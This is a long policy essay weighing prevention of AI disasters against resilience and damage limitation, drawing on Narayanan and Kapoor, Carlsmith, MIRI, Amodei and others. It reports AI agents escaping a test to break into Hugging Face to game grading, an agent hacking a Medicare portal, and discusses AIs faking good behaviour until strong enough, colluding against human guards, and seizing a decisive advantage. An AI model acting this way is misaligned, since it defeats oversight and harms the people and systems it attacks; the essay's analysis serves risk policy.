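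Narayanan and Kapoor also think that trying to control AI centrally can produce the kind of system people fear. For example, a chatbot could better judge whether a request is malicious if it could read the user's web history. But that would give the AI more access to sensitive data and more authority to make decisions, which goes against the basic computer security rule of giving every program only the access it needs.

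All this is a strong argument against relying on nonproliferation alone, but a weaker one against a temporary restriction that gives hospitals time to fix their software. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that nonproliferation draws attention away from better defences. That is a claim about how governments behave, and they offer no data for it.

### The exchange with Derek Thompson

The journalist Derek Thompson thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy and may be wrong about the danger. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called their essay one of the best and wisest things written about AI. He observed that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and the number and wages of radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable, were still rising.

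The case for alarm is that AI may soon write its own successors, each better than the last. Thompson cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who gives a 60% chance that this will happen by 2028. After that, past technologies would be a poor guide. Cars changed the world, Thompson writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Thompson also argues that new AI models gain abilities their developers did not foresee, which can justify "extraordinary" regulations that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

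Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter on 21 May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute also published. Thompson had not said exactly which regulations would count as extraordinary, so they proposed three features of extraordinary measures. Such a measure restricts people because of anticipated harm. It restricts those who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool criminals misuse. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

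Kapoor and Narayanan rate voluntary testing of models before release as a mild intervention. An executive order that required government approval for every new model would have all three marks. They ask anyone who favours extraordinary measures to say where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models or restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries. If no limit is stated, Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments to demand more power each time AI improves.

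The question is fair, but their first mark is biased against any policy meant to prevent the first disaster of its kind, because such a policy has to act on anticipated harm. If society could recover from the disaster, waiting for evidence does some harm, but people also learn from it. If society couldn't recover, the higher standard of justification applies to exactly the policies that have to be adopted before the evidence arrives. Kapoor and Narayanan do allow that precaution is sometimes warranted.

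### Encryption and flaw-finding tools

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue from history. In the 1990s the US government feared that encryption software would help criminals hide their messages. It controlled exports of the software, proposed a "backdoor" that would let officials read private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

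Their other main precedent, which is closer to AI, is the automated tools that programmers have used for years to find flaws in software. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. These tools find flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them, including criminals. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, in part because a company can examine its own systems far more thoroughly than an outsider can. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why society should need extraordinary measures for AI models that find flaws if it adapted to the earlier tools without them.

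Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier technologies caused harm. In the early years of the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government action on cybersecurity might have reduced the harm. They also mention dynamite, which terrorists used in bombings that led to a large and lasting expansion of government surveillance.

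The two main precedents, encryption and fuzzers, don't fit AI very well. Encryption is mostly a defensive technology, so restricting it hurt defenders more than attackers. A fuzzer reports a crash, and a person then has to work out whether the crash is useful and plan an attack around it, whereas the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 carried out the attack itself.

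Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, although it is no "silver bullet" while open-weight models are only months behind. If restriction can gain only a few months, they argue, the urgent task is to use them to build defences. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for people who report flaws in systems other than tech companies' products. They also want better screening of DNA orders and tighter tracking of dangerous materials to protect against biological attack. If a few months would not be enough, Thompson's side of the argument is much stronger.

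### What they changed their minds about in 2026

Four months later, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) were more worried, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find out how the test was graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they admitted that their original essay had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing. They also admitted that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now think agents may soon make cyberattacks widespread, and they call for urgent action.

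They still think events support their view that danger will grow gradually. The agents caused a scandal while they were far from able to do serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. But they now also want legal liability for what a company's agents do, standards for how AI companies run themselves, and more investment in AI control (methods for keeping agents within limits even if they are misaligned). Much of this would stop an incident before it reached the public, so it counts as prevention under most definitions of the loss event.

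By November they were describing their position as a broad portfolio of defences. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that resilience is the most neglected of these defences and "must become central". That neglect is a simpler reason to put resilience first. If governments and companies have spent very little on it, even someone who thinks prevention matters more overall could agree that the next dollar may do more good there than elsewhere.

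### Allies with other premises

Some people reach similar conclusions without thinking of AI as a normal technology. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that a dangerous capability appears first in a few expensive models and later in many cheap ones. Toner calls the time between the two an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to prepare. The argument holds whether AI changes the economy slowly or quickly, provided the buffer is long enough. But it is about misuse, and an AI system could also escape from the company that first built it, before the capability has spread to anyone else.

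Free-market writers go further than Narayanan and Kapoor in opposing restrictions. Adam Thierer, in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), used Aaron Wildavsky's contrast between anticipation and resilience to argue that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that society should deal with most problems as they arise. He would leave much of that to the courts, existing laws and people's own ability to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor want the government to pay for defences, require companies to report incidents and protect institutions that AI might weaken, so a libertarian could reject much of their "no regret" list.

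Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes the risk of extinction much more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as better protection against airborne disease and more secure software, without handing control of AI to a central authority. In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin's first choice if this wasn't enough was legal liability. If stronger measures were needed, Buterin proposed having a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, to give humanity more time to prepare.

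## The case for putting prevention first

People who put prevention first worry most about a failure that leaves nobody alive to recover from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold the strictest version of this view. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that any superintelligence built with methods like today's will kill everyone on Earth.

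If they are right, p is the only part of p × L that anyone can change. A system more capable than all of humanity would find a way around any backups and shutdown plans, so the loss would still be eight billion deaths.

The case for putting prevention first depends on two claims about an AI failure, that the harm would be total and that there would be no chance to learn from it and try again. Some people add that work on limiting damage takes attention away from prevention. Someone can accept any one of these three claims and reject the others, and some are better supported than others.

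### Whether the harm would be total

Planning to recover from a hostile superintelligence is more like planning for war than for a natural disaster, because a superintelligence, unlike an earthquake, would look for the weakest point in the defenses against it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), uses the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to hold up a sudden attack until French troops could arrive. French planners thought an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the forested Ardennes, so they left a gap in the line there. In May 1940 the German army crossed faster than that, and France fell.

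France did recover four years later, but only because other countries were still fighting. Humanity would have no such allies.

The comparison assumes an opponent strong enough to win, which is disputed. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) examines when AI systems would have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Carlsmith thinks it may be possible to stop any single AI from reaching that position by spreading power widely and continually improving defences. It would be harder to stop a group of AIs from reaching it together. People may come to rely on some AIs to guard against others, and those AIs could join an attack instead. If AIs seized power separately, months apart, people would have more time to deal with each one.

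Under Carlsmith's analysis, better-defended power grids and data centres count as prevention rather than damage limitation if the loss event is an AI takeover, because they help keep any AI from becoming strong enough to succeed. Someone who is certain that extinction can't be mitigated could therefore still want to pay for them.

The AI 2027 team holds a more moderate view. Three of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, set out what they and their critics agree on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The three accept that mechanisms other than alignment can help control weaker AI systems. But they expect those mechanisms to fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman, so they consider alignment extremely important for "strong AGI", which the article defines as AI that can do virtually everything the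 best humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. In November 2025, their median forecasts for when strong AGI would arrive were 2030, 2033 and 2035. If they are right, limiting the damage works for now but may stop working within a decade.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of extinction and, separately, a 50% chance of a recoverable disaster that would kill a million people (the numbers are invented). Extinction accounts for 80 million expected deaths and the recoverable disaster for 500,000. Defences that halve the death toll of the recoverable disaster would save 250,000 lives in expectation, about as many as cutting the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.997%.

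Prevention's apparently overwhelming advantage depends on a change so tiny that nobody could tell whether a research grant or a new law had produced it, whereas a hospital can test its backups. The advantage also depends on the forecast. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, extinction accounts for only 8,000 expected deaths, and the better defences save far more lives than eliminating that risk would.

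If only some AI failures are total, recovery plans still can't replace prevention, and anyone who forecasts a high risk of extinction has good reason to put prevention first. But limiting the damage is also worth funding, and someone who forecasts a very low risk could reasonably spend more on it than on preventing extinction.

### Whether there would be a second attempt

Engineers make most technologies safe by finding out what goes wrong and fixing it. *Irretrievability* argues that this won't work for superintelligence, and compares the problem to building space probes. In November 1982 NASA sent a software update to Viking 1, which had been operating on Mars for six years, to make better use of its failing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so NASA could no longer send the lander a correction.

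NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not reproduce those conditions exactly. This happened even though NASA had experience from earlier probes, a good understanding of the physics and years to prepare. The essay argues that AI companies are far less careful than NASA was.

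Developers get many attempts at the smaller parts of the problem, but that does little to answer the argument that they get only one at the whole. In one of the essay's examples, the founder of a shoe company gets many tries at designing a good shoe but only one at making the company succeed.

Carlsmith points out that existential risks, by definition, allow no second attempt, but that this is a reason to worry only if failure is reasonably likely on the first. Someone who drank a bottle of water containing deadly poison couldn't learn from the mistake, but people still drink bottled water because poison is so unlikely.

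People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, which engineers prepared for by working on similar problems with less at stake. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, Viking 1, succeeded too. AI developers can likewise learn from failures that don't kill everyone, for instance by catching a system that is trying to take over.

The value of those smaller failures as lessons depends mostly on whether they are enough like the fatal one. People learned a lot from the break-ins at Medicare and Hugging Face in 2026. But a more capable AI might work out what its developers were testing for and behave well until it was strong enough to win. Lessons from weaker systems would then be misleading, as the lessons of the First World War were for the French generals. Carlsmith considers this possibility particularly important but doesn't try to settle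 the question.

Developers might not know when they were making the critical attempt. Succeeding once wouldn't be enough either, because they would probably go on to build something more powerful.

### Whether limiting damage is a distraction

Governments have limited money and attention, so work on resilience could come at the expense of prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor make the opposite complaint, that nonproliferation draws attention away from better defences. Neither side has measured this trade-off in AI policy.

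Many people who fear the worst outcomes also support resilience. *What would actually reduce AI risk* (Todd, 2026) calls losing control of a sufficiently powerful AI "a mistake that can only be made once", but still recommends wastewater monitoring, protective equipment and rapid vaccines alongside alignment research and preparations for an international slowdown. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that wider use of AI may help defenders respond to cyberattacks and other threats.

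*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their view of AI but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is not normal, it would be too dangerous for society to let its defences fall behind the attackers.

These writers mainly object to treating resilience as a substitute for prevention, though they do disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about open-weight models. The case for putting prevention first is weakest when they complain that work on vaccines and backups distracts from prevention.

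### Halting AI development or slowing it down

MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's safe applications. Verification is a large part of the plan because the two countries don't trust each other. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

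The AI Futures Project wants a long slowdown. In its scenario *AI 2040* (2026), the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls joint regulation with China the "linchpin" of the plan, because American officials in the scenario believe they can't control AI while the two countries are racing.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

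Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. But the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. His proposed law would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block a dangerous model's release or even its training. That power would work much like licensing, and Lifland supports it.

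Some critics think Amodei's approach is far too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that careful management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström argues that slowing from 90 to 50 km/h isn't enough, because the driver needs to stop.

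All of these plans have to deal with competition. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement saying that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need.

One such tool might be a shared set of limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they can better understand and monitor their models. The levels would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss misses what a model learns in the second stage, such as how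 to write code.

Slowing down alone might hurt the United States less than people fear. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. These are reasons to think the United States could slow down first without losing too much, but they don't show that China would follow.

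### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic put some of this into practice by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

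Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the effect, and their median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so small because Anthropic delayed a training run but not its research. During the six weeks, its staff and their AI agents could still run experiments and improve their methods, so the model would start training later but with better methods. The main loss was whatever help the new model would have given to research in that time. If it would have made research 6% faster (a figure chosen for illustration), getting it six weeks late would set research back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days.

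The effect would be larger if newly pretrained models were the main bottleneck, because every later model might then also arrive six weeks late. But a delay at one company doesn't stop its competitors from reaching the same point first.

The estimate is a poor guide to what larger delays could achieve. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain that a real slowdown has to reduce the inputs to AI development, such as computing power or labour, or make companies use them less efficiently. They propose limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable to 15%, compared with 64% in their example of a company today.

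Amodei has proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026) modelled this idea in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The wait delays superintelligence by more than 60 days because it applies to each new model, but the delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

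| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
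| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year until AI progress accelerates rapidly by automating AI research | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates measure delays to different milestones, so they aren't strictly comparable. They also aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Still, they suggest that slowing research can gain much more time than postponing one training run. Even the cap may not provide enough time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use that year to negotiate something more lasting.

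Counting days also misses part of what Anthropic was trying to do. If work done during the six weeks makes the model harder to steal or less likely to be misaligned, it reduces the probability of disaster even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date.

An economic model suggests that safety research could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe without any slowdown. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) simulates moving computing power from customers to safety research, with most of the extra research done early. In the simulation, this cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk was lower to begin with. Cutting capabilities research as well lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. But the model assumes that more computing power for safety research produces knowledge that makes AI safer. Lifland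 doubts that companies are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help on the research.

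## The case for doing both in layers

If nobody can be sure that prevention will work, it makes sense to prepare for its failure as well. Engineers call this "defence in depth". They build several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may still hold. *Building global resilience to AI risks*, by the grant-making charity Founders Pledge, gives the example of a building, where safety rules make a fire less likely, and alarms, extinguishers and an evacuation plan limit the harm if one starts.

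### Why controls on AI models get weaker

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that governments and companies can't rely only on controlling which AI capabilities exist and who gets them. One reason, which Narayanan and Kapoor also give, is that training keeps getting cheaper, so more developers can afford it. In 2020 the computing needed to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models, each with more computing power than GPT-3 required.

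Controls also fail. Some developers release models without safeguards, users find ways around the safeguards on others, and thieves may steal a model. Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request. Controls that work can also block good uses. For example, removing a model's knowledge of virology to stop it from helping a terrorist make a virus also stops it from helping students and vaccine researchers with the subject.

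*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that people can get more dangerous abilities out of an existing model, for example by combining it with sensitive biological data. Controls on the model would miss this, but a DNA supplier could still refuse an order for dangerous DNA.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore call for adaptation, by which they mean changing the rest of society so that an AI capability does less harm even if it spreads just as widely. They would also keep the controls, because restrictions on only the most advanced models may stay workable and releasing a model in stages gives everybody else time to prepare.

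A shorter companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, compares AI to cars. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving helped prevent crashes, while seat belts, airbags and crumple zones made crashes less deadly. But the decline began only after cars had been on the roads for more than half a century, and Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than society can solve them.

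### One election, step by step

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Controls act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the last three, through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy.

One of their examples is election manipulation. The first two steps have already happened, because almost anyone can get AI tools that produce convincing text, audio and video. Suppose someone plans to flood social media with fake videos in which election officials give the wrong polling date. Avoidance makes this harder or riskier to try. Legislators can make election interference a crime, and platforms can require proof that a real person is behind each account, so one operator can't easily run thousands of fake ones.

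If the videos go out anyway, the initial harm is that voters believe them. Defence reduces the number who do. Cameras and editing software can attach a record of origin to genuine footage, platforms can detect and label the fakes, and public campaigns can teach people to check what they see. If many voters still stay at home on the right day, the wider effect is a result that doesn't reflect what people wanted, and perhaps unrest. The remedy is an impartial public investigation and, in an extreme case, another vote. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections.

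If the loss event is a stolen election, only the remedy limits the damage. Much of what Bernardi and colleagues recommend is therefore prevention that happens later in the chain of events.

The framework works less well for another of its examples, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI until nobody can oversee them. The suggested remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI systems from critical roles, which assumes that people still can. The suggested defences include alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people wish even when people can't supervise them. Alignment research is a form of prevention, so even someone who favours adaptation would rely on prevention here.

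### From one paragraph to a separate field

The layered approach now has limited official backing. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe resilience as a further layer of defence, on top of technical safeguards and companies' risk management. They reason that some risks arise only when AI systems interact with people, institutions and each other, so safeguards on a single model will miss them.

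More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the report, but it makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". For example, plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but software for detecting AI-generated content is at an early stage.

Opinion has moved further in Singapore, where more than 100 scientists, company staff and officials met in 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) divided the research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after development. It covered societal resilience in one paragraph at the end of the part on control. The 2026 edition made resilience a fourth area because growing numbers of incidents had convinced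 the contributors that trying to prevent harm was not enough.

Some of that growth is relabelling. The new part on resilience covers methods for tracking how AI models and agents spread, which the first edition had put under control. The reason for the change is also debatable, because it supports enforcing prevention as much as it supports resilience. The 2026 edition says that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce the risk, but that market incentives were too weak to get companies to act.

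### Layers that fail together

Extra layers help much less if they all fail for the same reason. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single technique.

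Real layers are usually somewhere in between. If half of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, such as a long power cut, all the layers fail together at least 5% of the time, however many there are. Fixing the power supply would do far more good than adding an eleventh layer.

Dung and Mai compared seven ways of aligning AI against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the easiest methods to use are training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. All three were vulnerable to the same five conditions, including an AI that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. The comparison rests on argument rather than experiment, but it suggests that combining the easiest methods adds less protection than it seems to. Dung and Mai conclude that a technique that fails for unusual reasons can deserve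 more investment than a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

This helps the case for damage limitation. Offline backups and food stores can fail, but not because a model faked good behaviour during training. Many newer defences lack this advantage because they use AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers what happens when the same kind of model writes software, defends it and tests it. If the model has a blind spot, it introduces a flaw when writing the software and then misses that flaw when defending and testing it. Using several models may not help much, because models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

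Layers can also depend on the same infrastructure or institution. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI was responsible for the agent's missing safeguards as well as for noticing the break-in and warning the Australian government, so one company's weaknesses affected both layers.

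A hostile AI would be the worst kind of shared cause of failure because it could look for ways to disable several layers at once. The layers are therefore least likely to fail independently in the disaster that pessimists fear most. Separate layers should work much better against criminals, equipment failures and error-prone AI agents.

### Measures that weaken another layer

Open-weight models give hospitals and small companies better defensive tools, but they weaken prevention because nobody can recall them after release. AI that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Emergency measures can also do harm, since shutting down critical infrastructure to contain an AI would hurt the people who depend on it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends that society prepare for this problem.

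These conflicts count against particular measures more than against the whole approach. For example, defenders can get powerful AI without open weights. Bengio and colleagues mention that governments could encourage AI companies to offer early, discounted access for resilience work. Bernardi and colleagues suggest using the most advanced models to find and fix flaws before weaker, widely available models can exploit them. But someone has to check how each measure affects the other layers, and a government department responsible for only one layer has little reason to.

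There is also a political conflict. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) warns that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword. Technology companies already use the word to promote their charitable projects and to argue against regulation. One objection is that this passes responsibility to people further down the line, who have to adjust to whatever the companies release.

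### Which layer gets the next dollar

It is easy to agree on doing both when nobody has to choose. The 2026 Singapore document lists research priorities, but its contributors did not all agree on how to rank them. Governments may have to choose, because their budgets are limited and a parliament may have time for only one AI law in a session.

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) describe three layers of protection: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and making sure that some people survive and can rebuild. A disaster has to get through all three to cause extinction, so halving its chance of getting through any one of them halves the risk. They therefore suggest spending the next dollar on the layer where it would reduce that chance by the largest proportion.

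Suppose a dangerous AI agent has a 20% chance of escaping from its developer and, if it escapes, a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe (the numbers are invented). Lowering the 20% to 18% helps as much as lowering the 50% to 45%, because either change cuts the overall risk from 10% to 9%.

The cheapest improvements to each layer usually come first, so a large budget should be spread over all three. But a small budget may be best spent on one, and some layers may not be worth funding at all. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, for example, it would be very hard to stop the catastrophe from becoming global. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares could apply the same reasoning to superintelligence and put everything into prevention.

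The argument for spreading the money assumes diminishing returns. That is plausible for research grants and backups, but an international halt to AI development might achieve little until every major power had joined. The rule also counts only extinction. Someone who also cares about smaller disasters would shift money towards prevention and early response, because plans for rebuilding civilisation help only after a global catastrophe.

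The case for layers is only a compromise unless there is evidence that additional effort would reduce risk by a similar amount in each layer. Founders Pledge thinks additional effort would currently reduce risk more in damage limitation, partly because that work is neglected, as Kapoor and colleagues also argue. It adds that competition between companies and countries is making prevention harder, and that damage limitation can build on existing methods of crisis management. But the only spending figure it gives is its own $156,770 grant to a think tank, which doesn't show how total spending on the two compares.

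Bengio and colleagues give more figures for resilience funding, including UK government grants of up to £4 million in total. They compare these with investment in AI as a whole, such as the $500 billion pledged for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The comparison shows that resilience gets little money, but spending on safety research would also look small next to Stargate.

Simons and colleagues have begun to measure what companies contribute to resilience. They adapted a method for rating countries so that it can rate companies that offer AI agents. They use it to assess how a company's choices affect how exposed society is to failures, how well it copes when they happen, and how well it adapts later. They tried it on Microsoft's public documents.

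Documents can show that a company gives customers a tool for monitoring agents, but not how much harm the tool averts. Estimates of how well prevention works have a similar weakness. Gan's simulation, for example, is built on the assumption that more safety research makes AI safer. A government could learn more by paying some hospitals to practise restoring their systems from backups, then comparing how long those hospitals and others take to resume normal work after real cyberattacks.

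## Does the value of limiting damage depend less on the forecast?

In the simplest arithmetic, the value of limiting damage depends on the forecast just as much as the value of prevention does. If a loss event has probability p and severity L, a measure that cuts the severity by a fraction s reduces the expected loss by p × s × L, and one that cuts the probability by a fraction r reduces it by p × r × L. Both reductions are proportional to p, so someone who thinks the event is 200 times as likely as someone else does will value either measure 200 times as highly.

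Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 billion. One measure would cut its severity by 10% and another would cut its probability by 10%, each for $20 million. A sceptic puts the chance of the disaster at 0.1% and a worried forecaster puts it at 20%, which are roughly the final estimates of the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. (Numbers in this section without a named source are illustrative.)

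The sceptic rejects both measures because each saves only $1 million of a $10 million expected loss. The worried forecaster accepts both because each saves $200 million of a $2,000 million expected loss. The sceptic wouldn't even pay $20 million to make the disaster impossible, because that would save only $10 million.

If people with such different forecasts do agree on limiting damage, this formula can't explain why. The most obvious explanation is that limiting damage has some other benefit as well.

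### Co-benefits

If a measure costs C and brings a co-benefit B whether or not the disaster happens, its net benefit is p × s × L + B − C. It is worth buying when p is above a threshold:

p* = (C − B) / (s × L)

Without a co-benefit, the threshold in the example is 20 / (0.1 × 10,000) = 2%, which lies between the two forecasts. The table shows how it changes as the co-benefit grows. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

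| Co-benefit | Threshold | Net benefit to the sceptic | Net benefit to the worried forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | −19 | +180 |
| 15 | 0.5% | −4 | +195 |
| 25 | Below zero | +6 | +205 |

A co-benefit of $25 million is more than the measure costs, so both forecasters accept the measure. Strictly speaking, a measure is "no-regret" only if its co-benefit exceeds its cost. With a co-benefit of $19.5 million, the sceptic would still accept the measure, but someone who put the chance of disaster at 0.01% would not.

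The same threshold applies to prevention, with r in place of s, and prevention can have co-benefits too. Patching a hospital's software, which counts as prevention if the loss event is harm to patients, also keeps out ordinary criminals. Alignment research can make a chatbot better at following instructions, which customers will pay for. A food stockpile reserved for AI disasters limits damage but has no co-benefit, so the sceptic would probably reject it. Co-benefits can therefore explain why people agree on a measure, but they don't favour damage limitation over prevention.

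Two people who both support a measure may want to spend very different amounts on it. Suppose the first $20 million cuts severity by ten percentage points and brings the $25 million co-benefit, while each further ten-point cut costs twice as much as the last and brings no co-benefit. The sceptic stops after the first cut. The worried forecaster values each cut at $200 million and so continues through the fourth, which costs $160 million. That brings the total to $300 million, 15 times what the sceptic spends.

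### Agreement about one route to disaster

Lowering the probability of disaster by a fixed number of percentage points is worth the same at any forecast. A cut of 0.05 points saves $5 million whether the probability falls from 0.1% to 0.05% or from 20% to 19.95%.

Cuts like this arise when people agree about one route to disaster and disagree about the others. Both forecasters might think there is a 0.05% chance that thieves steal an AI model and cause the disaster with it, while the worried forecaster's other 19.95 percentage points come from AI systems that act on their own. Security that made theft impossible would then be worth $5 million to each of them, even though their overall forecasts differ 200-fold. A plan that halved the damage done with stolen models would be worth $2.5 million to each. They agree on the value of each measure, whether it prevents the disaster or limits the damage,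 because they agree about the risk of theft.

People with different forecasts can agree in practice, probably in large part because their forecasts are much closer for smaller disasters than for extinction. They should therefore put similar values on damage limitation, which mostly helps with smaller disasters.

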